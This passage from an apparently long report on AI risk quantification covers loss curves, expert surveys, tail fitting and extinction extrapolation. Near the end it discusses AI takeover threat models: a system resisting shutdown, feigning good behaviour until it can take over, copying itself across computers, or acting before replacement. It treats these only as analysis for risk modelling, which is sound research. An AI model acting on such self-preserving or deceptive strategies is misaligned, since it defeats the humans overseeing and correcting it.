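The gap arose during testing, when Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10bn to $100bn. Six experts who tried out the survey had pointed out that $10bn was too low, and according to Saeri and colleagues, some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The team decided against adding a sixth level, which they thought would demand more of the experts without making the results much more precise. That choice was reasonable for ranking 24 risks, but the gap is a serious problem for a loss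 curve, since the missing range would include the $50bn cyberattack in the invented event set and many other large partial failures.

### Different harms on one scale

The experts rated other types of harm as well as financial loss, and the same severity level is not equally bad for each type. Catastrophic harm begins at $100bn or a million deaths, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. The figures in California's law imply $20m per person. At that value, a million deaths would be as bad as a $20tn loss, which is 200 times the study's financial threshold.

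The threshold for a catastrophe is therefore much easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths, and the 21.5% could mostly reflect expensive failures that kill few people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Asking about deaths and dollars separately would have avoided the comparison but required at least twice as many questions.

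Comments from the panel show that experts also disagreed about what to count:

- Some treated "catastrophic" as $20bn a year, presumably because $100bn over five years comes to that, and wrote that AI-assisted scams or cyberattacks had already passed it. Another described a single disaster in which an AI system running laboratory experiments creates a deadly virus.
- One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole gained from AI.
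- One asked whether harm meant all the harm that AI causes or only the difference from a world without AI.
- One counted investors' losses in AI start-ups that larger rivals drive out of business, which are mostly transfers.

The first disagreement matters most for a curve. An expert who adds up five years of scams is estimating the total loss, as in an aggregate curve, while one who imagines a single disaster is estimating the largest single loss, as in an occurrence curve. The average of their answers is not an estimate of either quantity.

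### Twenty-four risks do not make one curve

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 24 risks into an overall chance of catastrophe because they did not ask the panel for a joint probability and expect catastrophes from different risks to be correlated. The overall chance depends heavily on that correlation. If the other catastrophes happened only when the one from the most likely risk did, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the same as for that risk alone. If 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, it would be 85%.

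Some of the risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics (races between developers or countries) cause harm mainly by making other failures more likely. One panellist rated lack of transparency low because its consequences already appear under other risks. Copying all 24 distributions into an event set would count many losses twice.

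A survey designed for a loss curve would ask about all AI losses together. It could ask how likely AI is to cause at least $1bn of losses next year, then $10bn, $100bn and $1tn, with a fixed rule for which losses count. Experts could then divide the total among causes. The survey would capture less of the detail that specialists can provide, but nobody would have to guess how to combine 24 answers.

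### Who answered, and how far they disagreed

People who sign up for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. Of the 826 experts invited directly or through other participants, 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. The experts rated risks in their own fields, where they may be especially concerned. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

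Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They chose specialists because generalists may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. Together, these points are a good reason to trust the panel's comparisons between risks more than the probabilities themselves.

The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities measures how much the average varies with the choice of experts, not how widely their opinions range. The team calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new panels at random from the experts who answered and averaging each panel's answers. An average of 21.5% could come from a panel that agrees on that figure or from one split evenly between 43% and zero. The interval also doesn't account for any bias the whole panel shares.

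The experts' typical ratings clustered around substantial harm. They disagreed most sharply about how many points to give catastrophic harm, the top level, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. The middle of the curve is therefore probably more reliable than the top end. Cybercrime and fraud already cause mid-sized losses every year, so experts can compare their estimates with these.

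### A tournament with a higher threshold

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced much lower numbers. Its forecasters defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues report estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 from such tournaments, compared with their own panel's 21.5% for one risk alone.

Different definitions could explain most of this gap. The Delphi threshold is 800 times lower in deaths, and a $100bn loss with no deaths also meets it. A power law fitted to a 21.5% chance of at least a million deaths and a 0.35% chance of at least 800 million would have a tail index of about 0.62. The index would be about 1.15 if the chance of at least 800 million deaths were 0.01%. Both tails are heavy, and they would be heavier if part of the 21.5% reflects financial losses, because the chance of a million deaths would then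 be lower.

The results of the two exercises are compatible, but neither confirms the other, because a falling curve can pass through almost any pair of estimates in which the larger loss is less likely. The tournament also took place three years earlier, when AI systems could do much less. To find out whether the two groups disagree, researchers would have to ask both the same question at the same time.

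Saeri and colleagues write that their results are broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, and they cite a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200bn loss. That is a wide margin. Dividing the 21.5% estimate by ten would lengthen the return period from about 21 years to about 230.

### Estimating each step of an attack

An expert who gives 21.5 points to catastrophic harm has to imagine every route to it at once. Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, ask smaller questions instead. Murray and colleagues build a loss estimate in six steps, which they have tested most thoroughly on AI-assisted cyberattacks:

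1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, and keep the combinations that best represent the risk.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI adds, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills.
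5. Ask experts how the values in the second step would change at different levels of the indicators.
6. Combine all the estimates by simulation.

An invented example of an attack on companies' payment systems shows how the parts fit together:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 80 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of entering the network | 50% | 60% |
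| Chance of then reaching the payment system | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then moving the money | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5m | $6m |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 65 |
| Expected annual damage | $50m | $389m |

No single estimate rises by more than 60%, but expected damage becomes almost eight times as large because the increases multiply. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who sets each of the six estimates 30% too high will overstate the damage almost fivefold.

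The baseline in the third step separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that criminals would do anyway, a separation the Delphi survey left to each expert. The baseline can also be partly checked against crime records. With the indicators, the analyst can look up new values when a developer releases a model with a higher test score, without calling the experts together again. This relies on the test score predicting what real attackers can do, and Murray and colleagues call benchmarks imperfect measures of capability.

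For each value, an expert gives a most likely figure and a confidence interval. The elicitation follows the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method. A computer then fits a distribution to each answer. It draws a value from each distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

The result depends heavily on whether the errors are related. Suppose each of the six estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5. If an expert is too pessimistic about everything, the errors compound, and the product is wrong by a factor of 64. A simulation that draws each value separately assumes that the errors are independent.

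Uncertainty about the values also differs from random variation between years. Even if every value in the table were right, some years would bring five successful attacks and others fifteen. To get exceedance curves, an analyst can draw one set of values, simulate many years with it to produce one curve, and then repeat with new values. The spread between the curves shows how uncertain the experts are about the values, as Kaplan and Garrick wanted.

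Few people know both AI and fields such as biological weapons, so Murray and colleagues are also exploring language models as estimators, after checking the models' answers against those of human experts. A model can answer thousands of such questions cheaply. But answers from one model are not independent, so averaging a hundred of them would not remove an error they share.

The method suits losses with a clear sequence of events. A forced withdrawal could fit, since someone must find a flaw, the government must act on it, and customers must lack a good substitute. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. A repricing loss that spreads from technology shares to the wider economy would probably be just as hard to break into steps. The Delphi panel rated inequality and unemployment,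 but its experts had to judge the whole process at once.

### Estimates in powers of ten

Even a small question can be too hard to answer with a single number. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to choose bands instead, each covering roughly a power of ten in likelihood or severity. They adapt a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers can often calculate a system's risk from the failure rates of its parts. Modern AI systems don't divide into such parts, and fine-tuning or a new release can change how they behave. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precise probabilities would be misleading with so little history to derive them from.

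Assessors start from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They record their evidence and assumptions for every estimate. To get the probability of a scenario, they multiply the probabilities that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. Murray and colleagues describe a ten-level matrix that then combines this probability with a severity ranging from marginal to globally catastrophic.

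Bands make it easier for experts to agree, since two people who would argue over 2% and 5% can both choose "1% to 10%". Bands also make the uncertainty visible, but that uncertainty grows quickly when assessors multiply them. If each of the three probabilities could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

A curve built from bands therefore has an upper and a lower edge. Suppose assessors give one scenario a yearly chance of 0.1% to 1% and a loss of $10bn to $100bn. They give a second scenario, which can't happen in the same year as the first, a yearly chance of 0.01% to 0.1% and a loss of $100bn to $1tn. The yearly chance of losing at least $30bn could then be as low as 0.01%, if the first scenario always costs less than $30bn, or as high as 1.1%, if it always costs more. An insurer could not set a price from a range that wide, but it could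 still see that both scenarios matter and that better evidence about the size of the first loss would narrow the range more than better evidence about the likelihood of the second.

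## Fitting the tail from recorded losses

Records of past losses could narrow such a wide range. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, lets an analyst estimate the chance of even larger losses from a few dozen large ones. Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high sea dikes should be. The method requires losses in a common unit and a nearly complete record of losses above some size, but public records of AI incidents meet neither condition.

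### AI incident records

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tracker takes reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and adds severity ratings from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm. High ratings are rare. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5.

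To measure how concentrated the ratings are, Giudici and colleagues extended the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Environmental harm has the highest value, 0.461, and malicious content the lowest, 0.359. The index would be about 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, so environmental harm comes first because nearly all incidents have the same low rating for it. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the types with the highest values may deserve a closer look when governments set priorities, but they warn that a higher value doesn't mean greater severity.

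Like the ranked levels of political harm, the ratings give only an order, so they don't determine the tail index. For direct financial harm, ratings of 5 are roughly 120 to 150 times rarer than ratings of at least 1. The tail index is about 0.5 if each step up the scale means ten times the loss, and about 1.1 if each step means three times the loss. Both conversions fit the ratings equally well, and telling which is closer to the truth would require dollar figures.

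Some severity ratings don't measure the harm an analyst cares about. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 75 incidents from 2014 to 2025 involving self-driving cars and driver-assistance software. It uses ratings that class 96% of the incidents as negligible or minor, the two lowest categories, and none as severe. Yet people died in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. Abraham and colleagues think the ratings, which describe effects on national security, reflect regulatory or social impact more than physical harm. One of the three incidents rated above minor was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software.

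The database relies on media reports, so it also misses many events. Abraham and colleagues compared it with collision records from California, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell to almost zero but media coverage rose. Reports reached the database an average of 170 days after the event, so the most recent months look safer than they were.

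Missing reports distort the frequency of incidents and can also distort the tail. Suppose journalists are twice as likely to report a loss that is ten times as large. More of the small losses then go missing, and the estimated tail index is too low by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, so a true index of 1.3 would look like 1.0. Companies that settle their most expensive failures in secret would push the estimate up. An analyst can avoid both problems by using only losses too large to hide, but for AI that leaves very few.

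### Fitting losses above a threshold

For a wide range of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If u is the threshold, the probability that a loss above u also exceeds x is

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β says how spread out the losses above u are, and the shape ξ says how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail index α is 1/ξ. If β also equals ξ × u, the formula reduces to the power law, or Pareto tail:

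P(X > x | X > u) = (u/x)^α.

An analyst has to choose the threshold before fitting the tail. If it is too low, ordinary losses that follow a different pattern bias the index, and if it is too high, too few losses remain to estimate it. Most analysts plot the average amount by which losses exceed the threshold, for many different thresholds. If the tail follows a power law with a finite average, this amount grows linearly with the threshold. Analysts can also estimate the index at each threshold and look for a range where it stays steady.

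The simplest estimate of the index, the Hill estimator, uses the ratio of each loss to the threshold:

α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u),

where n is the number of losses above u. Its standard error is about α̂/√n, so quadrupling the number of losses halves the error. Take five invented losses above a $1bn threshold: $1.2bn, $1.5bn, $2bn, $4bn and $20bn. The logarithms of their ratios to $1bn add up to 5.66, so the index is 5/5.66, or 0.88, with a standard error of 0.39. Without the $20bn loss, the estimate would be 1.50. One event can decide whether the tail looks moderately heavy or extremely heavy.

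In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. They fitted the tail only to epidemics above a threshold of about 200,000 deaths. The 25 epidemics above it account for about 98% of all the recorded deaths.

The fitted shape is 1.62 (standard error 0.52), which corresponds to a tail index of 0.62. Cirillo and Taleb got similar results from 10,000 copies of the data in which they randomly changed each death toll by up to 20%, so errors of that size in ancient death tolls matter little. But every copy contains the same 72 epidemics, so this test doesn't measure how much the estimate would vary with a different 2,500 years of history. The standard error estimates that variation, and it gives a 95% interval for the index of about 0.38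 to 1.67. The best estimate is well below 1, but values above 1 are still plausible.

### The 1-in-1,000-year loss

The invented event set from earlier in the report has losses of at least $50bn at a rate of about 0.06 a year. Suppose that, instead of coming in three fixed sizes, these losses follow a Pareto tail that starts at $50bn. Losses then reach x at a rate of 0.06 × ($50bn/x)^α a year. Setting that rate to 0.001 and solving for x gives the 1-in-1,000-year loss:

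x = $50bn × 60^(1/α).

| Tail index | 1-in-100-year loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $120bn | $390bn |
| 1 | $300bn | $3tn |
| 0.7 | $650bn | $17tn |

All three tails give the same frequency for losses of $50bn or more. The heaviest tail gives a 1-in-100-year loss about five times as large as the lightest does, and a 1-in-1,000-year loss about 45 times as large. The estimated loss depends more on the tail index the further an analyst extrapolates beyond the data.

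Suppose the analyst has 25 losses and estimates an index of 1. The standard error is 1/√25, or 0.2, so the 95% interval for the index is about 0.61 to 1.39. The 1-in-1,000-year loss could be anywhere from $0.95tn to $42tn. The lower figure is about twice Verisk's 1-in-100-year insured loss from natural catastrophes, and the upper one is about a third of a year's world output. A generalised Pareto fit would usually give a wider range, because it also estimates β.

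Twenty-five losses is also an optimistic assumption. At 0.06 a year, recording 25 losses of at least $50bn would take more than 400 years. An analyst with that many must have used a much lower threshold, such as $100m, and assumed that the tail keeps the same shape up to $50bn and beyond. The interval is calculated under that assumption, so it does not account for a jump to a different kind of disaster above the recorded losses. It also treats the rate of 0.06 as known. With an index of 1, halving the rate would halve the 1-in-1,000-year loss to $1.5tn.

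Losses from different years may not come from the same distribution either. The 25 losses might span several generations of AI models with different abilities, users and safeguards. Using only losses from the latest generation would avoid mixing them but might leave three or four, and with four the standard error is half the index.

### Infinite averages and maximum losses

The average loss is infinite when the tail index is 1 or less because larger losses don't become rare fast enough. With an index of 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. In the invented case, losses between $50bn and $500bn therefore add about $6.9bn to the average annual loss. Losses between $500bn and $5tn add another $6.9bn, as does every further tenfold range, so the total has no limit. With an index below 1, each tenfold range adds more than the one before.

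Any actual list of losses has a finite average, so an infinite mean in the underlying distribution is easy to miss. An analyst would calculate an ordinary-looking average, then see it jump whenever a new record loss occurred. To detect this, Cirillo and Taleb plot the largest event's share of the total as more events are added. The share shrinks towards zero if the underlying mean is finite, but for epidemics it doesn't.

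Real losses do have a maximum, since an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, build that maximum into the calculation. If losses lie between a minimum L and a maximum H, they convert each loss y into

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

For losses far below H, z is almost the same as y. As y approaches H, z goes to infinity. The converted losses have no upper limit, so an analyst can fit a power law to them and then convert the result back. The average that comes out is finite, and Taleb and Cirillo call it the shadow mean. For a Pareto tail that starts at L, it is

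L + (H − L) × e^(L/H) × (L/H)^α × Γ(1 − α, L/H),

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which statistical software can calculate.

Taking world population as the maximum death toll, Cirillo and Taleb estimate a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above their threshold, while the plain average is 13.9 million. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the method to wars and finds a shadow mean almost three times the plain average at the lower thresholds. Plain averages tend to be too low because most historical records are too short to include the worst events.

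For the invented AI losses, the formula gives these average annual losses:

| Tail index | No maximum | Maximum of $100tn | Maximum of $1,000tn | Maximum of $80,000tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6bn | $6bn | $6bn | $6bn |
| 1 | Infinite | $24bn | $31bn | $44bn |
| 0.7 | Infinite | $81bn | $168bn | $645bn |

The highest maximum, $80,000tn, is the value of 8 billion lives at $10m each. With an index of 2, the choice of maximum makes no difference to the average. With an index of 0.7, raising the maximum from $100tn to $80,000tn multiplies the average by eight, and no one can tell from loss records which maximum is right. The 1-in-1,000-year loss is much less sensitive. At an index of 0.7, a maximum of $100tn lowers it only from $17tn to $16tn, so an analyst who fits a very heavy tail can report points on the curve with more confidence than they can report the average.

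Insurers are in a better position because their contracts state the maximum. A policy that pays at most $50,000 can't have an infinite average payout, however heavy the tail of the customer's losses. But Taleb and Cirillo point out that a reinsurer may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk, and each one adds to the maximum it could lose at once. An insurer of AI failures would have to add up the policy limits of all its customers who use the same model.

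### Borrowed cyber losses

Analysts can also use loss data from better-recorded risks. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, suggests cloud outages and similar events. Cybercrime records are much larger. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, analysed 60,985 losses that victims reported to the French gendarmerie. Their algorithm fits ordinary losses and the tail together and automatically chooses the threshold where the tail begins, here about €10,000. The tail index above that threshold is 1.24, so the average loss is finite, which they regard as a condition for insuring the risk.

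That conclusion is less secure than one might expect from the size of the sample. Dacorogna and colleagues give a margin of only about 0.02 on either side of 1.24, but at the same threshold the Hill estimator gives 1.04, which is close to the point where the average becomes infinite. The choice of method changes the estimate by far more than the reported margin. In the invented case, lowering the index from 1.24 to 1.04 raises the 1-in-1,000-year loss from $1.4tn to $2.6tn.

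Extending the French index to large AI losses is a much bigger extrapolation, because a $50bn loss is about five million times the French threshold. The complaints also record what each victim lost, while an exceedance curve for AI needs the total loss from each event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, warns that accumulation could give AI losses a heavy tail. If a few events reach a very large number of victims, losses per event can have a heavy tail even when losses per victim have a fairly light one.

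*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) borrows less from recorded losses. It uses a public database of cyber incidents to check that its categories of loss occur in practice, and known losses from ransomware, software failures and payment outages to check that its dollar amounts are realistic. It does not use either to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims. This narrower use is easier to defend, but the frequency and the tail index must then come from another source, usually expert estimates.

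### Lookalike distributions

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, combines borrowed data with expert judgement. A "lookalike" distribution describes a similar process without AI, such as older warehouse machinery. Because AI might fail in ways the old machinery could not, Perrier adds a heavy tail:

F_AI(x) = (1 − ε) × F_old(x) + ε × F_tail(x).

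Each F gives the probability that a loss is at most x. With probability 1 − ε the loss comes from the old distribution, and with the small probability ε it comes from a heavy-tailed one, such as a generalised Pareto distribution. Experts choose ε and the shape of the tail, then revise both as data on the AI system arrive.

Perrier tries this on an imaginary delivery business that uses AI for forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. AI cuts the typical picking time from 10 units to 8, but has a 2% chance of causing a far longer delay. In one simulation, using AI in all three stages lowers the chance that the combined result exceeds 30 from 17% to 5%, but raises the average over the worst 5% of cases from about 50 to 63.

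Perrier put the heavy tail into the model, so these results are not evidence that AI has a heavier tail. The results also depend on how the stages interact. In a second simulation, where the business moves between normal operation and minor or major failure, the fully automated version did worse on average as well as in the worst cases.

Updating the model works well for ordinary losses, but its estimate of the tail improves slowly. If ε is 2%, about two in a hundred losses come from the tail. With two observations, the standard error of the tail index is about 70% of the index. A company could therefore estimate its AI system's everyday errors very accurately while its estimate of the worst ones still depended mostly on the experts' original guess.

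### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers also have too few disasters to fit a loss distribution, so they model accidents step by step, much as Murray and colleagues do for cyberattacks. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) checks such models against 99 nuclear incidents and accidents from 1952 to 2009. Each killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage.

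The recorded losses follow a power law with an index of 0.7, plus or minus 0.1. The engineers' curve, from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, falls quickly beyond $1bn. According to Sornette and colleagues, losses above $1bn are about a hundred times rarer in the models than in the records.

The number of major accidents is weaker evidence. For the most common type of reactor, the most pessimistic estimate that Sornette and colleagues cite is one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation. The world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 years in total, so engineers should have expected 1 to 1.5 such accidents. There were three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. But if the expected number was 1.25, the middle of that range, chance alone would produce three or more about 13% of the time.

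Sornette and colleagues use a simple model of cascading failures to explain how the engineers' curve could be so far off. At each stage, the accident continues with probability β, and the next stage does Λ times as much damage as the one before. If Λ is greater than 1, large losses follow a power law with index |ln β|/ln Λ.

| Fitted to | Chance of continuing (β) | Growth in damage (Λ) | Implied tail index |
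|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' curve | 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| Recorded losses | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.5 |

The implied index for the records is somewhat lower than the 0.7 that Sornette and colleagues measured directly, but the gap between the two rows is still very large, and it comes from differences of only about 5% in each input. Few experts could reliably tell a 90% chance from a 95% chance, so anyone who builds an AI loss curve from a long chain of estimated steps could make the same error without noticing. In the invented case, lowering the index from 2.2 to 0.7 raises the 1-in-1,000-year loss from about $0.3tn to $17tn.

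Better safety rules seem to have affected the frequency of nuclear incidents more than their severity. After Chernobyl, incidents became about 70% less frequent, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the relative likelihood of large and small losses. If AI safeguards worked the same way, they would lower the whole exceedance curve without making its tail any lighter. The evidence that the tail stayed the same is limited, however. When Sornette and colleagues estimated the tail index for 25 events at a time, the results clustered around 0.7, but estimates from so few events have standard errors of at least 0.14 and could miss a moderate improvement.

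The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool compiled the database from archives, newspapers and press reports, which probably missed many small incidents and so made the tail look heavier. It also covers many kinds of nuclear facility, while the engineers' curve covers only power reactors. Sornette and colleagues say the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a thin tail from a scenario model, but it doesn't justify giving AI losses an index of 0.7.

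### Extending a power law to extinction

Extending a fitted power law far enough gives a probability of human extinction. *The curve of AI death*, a blog post, argues that deaths from plagues and wars follow power laws, so forecasters should start by assuming the same of deaths from AI unless they have strong evidence against it. The curve for AI might be "spikier", but the post argues that the thought experiments behind all-or-nothing forecasts are too weak to justify abandoning the power law. Its author also set up prediction markets on smaller death tolls, because a correct bet on extinction could never be paid out.

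Suppose AI disasters that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a century. Extinction would kill 8 million times that minimum. With a tail index of 1, the annual probability of extinction would be about one in 800 million. With the index of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb found for epidemics, it would be about one in 2 million. Both figures are far below most published values of p(doom).

People with a high p(doom) can run the same calculation backwards to reject the power law. If extinction has a 10% chance over some period and the index is 1, we should expect about one disaster in that period that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and more than 800 that kill at least a million people. Hardly anyone who gives extinction a 10% chance expects that many disasters. Either the 10% is far too high, or the power law stops holding somewhere below extinction. Those who keep the 10% often expect a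 hostile superintelligent AI to kill everyone or no one, and no curve fitted to smaller disasters would capture that risk.

A plain power law can also overstate the probability of extinction. It gives some probability to 16 billion deaths, twice the number of people alive, so the true curve must fall faster as deaths approach the whole population. How much faster depends on the method. Taleb and Cirillo's conversion gives extinction a probability of exactly zero, because losses approach the maximum but never reach it. Counting every result above 8 billion deaths as extinction gives the figures of one in 800 million and one in 2 million. Records of smaller disasters can't show which method is right, because the two differ only where there are no records.

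Uncertainty about the index raises the estimated probability of extinction. If an analyst thinks that 1 and 0.62 are equally likely, the probability is the average of the two results, about one in 4 million. That is 200 times the figure for an index of 1 alone, because almost all of the average comes from the heavier tail, with an index of 0.62.

Doubts about the power law itself matter even more. Suppose the analyst is 99% sure that it applies, but thinks extinction has a 0.1% chance each year if it doesn't. The combined probability is about one in 100,000 a year, and more than 90% of it comes from the 1% chance that the power law is wrong. To estimate that part, the analyst still has to judge the arguments about how a superintelligent AI would behave, even though the power law seemed to make this unnecessary.

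## Whether severe AI losses form a continuum or two clusters

People who expect a hostile superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or no one have a serious objection to estimating full severity distributions. If severe AI losses are either small because people stop them or total because nobody can, the middle of the distribution is nearly empty, and a full curve would add little to an endpoint scenario.

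### The argument for a decisive takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the view that the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The argument for this view usually starts from two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed, that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal and that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. In Bostrom's best-known example, a system told to make paperclips gets rid of humans because they might turn it off.

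In Kasirzadeh's analysis, an AI takeover reinforces itself because each gain in computing power makes the system better at gaining more and leaves people less able to intervene. Nothing would limit a superintelligent system the way scarce prey limits the number of predators. Losses would therefore be either small, because people stopped a weak system early, or total, because they couldn't stop a strong one. A capable system would also have a reason to behave well until it could take over, so there might be few clumsy attempts that do moderate damage.

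The cascade model that Sornette and colleagues used for nuclear accidents produces a power law because it assumes that an accident has the same chance of continuing at every stage. Suppose an AI incident starts with $1bn of damage and does ten times as much at each further stage, up to $100tn. The chance of continuing could be 34% at every stage, or it could rise from 1% after the first stage to 50%, 90%, 99% and finally 99.9% because the system becomes harder to stop.

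| Damage when the incident ends | Constant chance of continuing | Rising chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 66% | 99% |
| $10bn | 22% | 0.5% |
| $100bn | 7.6% | 0.05% |
| $1tn | 2.6% | 0.005% |
| $10tn | 0.9% | Less than 0.001% |
| $100tn | 0.45% | 0.45% |

Both versions give the same chance of total loss. But about one in three incidents end with losses between $10bn and $10tn in the constant version, compared with one in 180 in the rising version. Whether severe losses form a continuum or two clusters therefore depends mainly on whether an AI incident becomes easier or harder to stop as the damage grows.

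There are good reasons to expect either a continuum or two clusters. A system that has copied itself to thousands of computers is harder to shut down than one in a single data centre, which favours two clusters. But a government that ignores a $1bn incident may use every means it has against a $1tn one. A system could also misjudge its chances, or act too early because its developer is about to replace it, and people might then defeat it only after heavy losses. A forceful government response or a failed attempt of this kind would put losses in the middle of the distribution, though neither rules out a separate cluster at the top.

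### An accumulative path to collapse

Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an unrecoverable collapse. The paper illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has spread to democracies. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with domestic problems to work together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

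On this path, the damage comes from many AI systems that each affect a few parts of society, rather than from one system that reaches everything. Years of mid-sized losses would come before the collapse, so the middle of the distribution would be well populated.

Erosion can raise the probability of collapse even if the shocks get no worse. Suppose losses of at least $50bn happen at a rate of 0.06 a year and follow a power law with a tail index of 1. If society can recover from any loss below $30tn, the chance of a loss it cannot recover from is 0.01% a year. If erosion lowers that limit to $3tn, the chance rises to 0.1%.

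An ordinary event set would miss this change because the compound Poisson model treats losses as independent. To include it, an analyst would have to make the loss from each event depend on the damage from earlier events. The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario would do far less harm in a society that still trusted its institutions.

Even the accumulative path doesn't guarantee a continuous range of losses, because it also ends at a tipping point, where a society that could have recovered from one shock collapses under a slightly larger one. The distribution could therefore include many losses of intermediate severity, then a gap, then a cluster of total losses.

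Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which began as a local outbreak and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly but weak evidence for unrecoverable collapse, since economies recovered.

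Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and recommends better monitoring and simulations. The paper argues that the accumulative path is possible, but it gives no probabilities and no estimate of how quickly resilience declines, so an analyst can't take a rate for an event set from it.

### Random movement across a threshold

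Both paths involve a tipping point. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models one mathematically with a single control parameter, c, which might stand for the computing power used in training, a system's autonomy, or the intensity of attacks on it. The system stays in a safe state, with zero loss, until c exceeds a critical value, c*. The safe state then disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one.

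The parameter moves randomly, so it sometimes crosses the threshold by chance. The probability that the loss Y exceeds some amount y is

P(Y > y) = P(c ≥ c* + η(y)),

where η(y) is how far past the threshold the parameter must go to cause a loss that large.

Whether this produces two clusters or a continuum depends on η. Perrier's theorem assumes that η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows, so even the slightest crossing can cause an enormous loss. The result is an endpoint scenario, in which the probability of a loss exceeding y levels off at the probability of crossing.

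Perrier's worked example uses a simple tipping point called a fold, where the size of the jump grows with the square root of the parameter's distance past the threshold. Losses are therefore small just past the threshold and become huge only far beyond it. This means η(y) grows with y, contrary to the theorem's assumption. The losses form a continuum, with a power-law tail only if the parameter's own movements have one.

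In an invented example, the threshold is three units above the parameter's normal level, and each unit beyond that adds $100bn to the loss. The table compares a parameter that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, a parameter that has a power-law tail with an index of 2, and a tipping point where every crossing causes total loss.

| Share of crossings that cost at least | $100bn | $200bn | $1tn |
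|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve parameter | 2.3% | 0.02% | Almost 0% |
| Heavy-tailed parameter | 56% | 36% | 5% |
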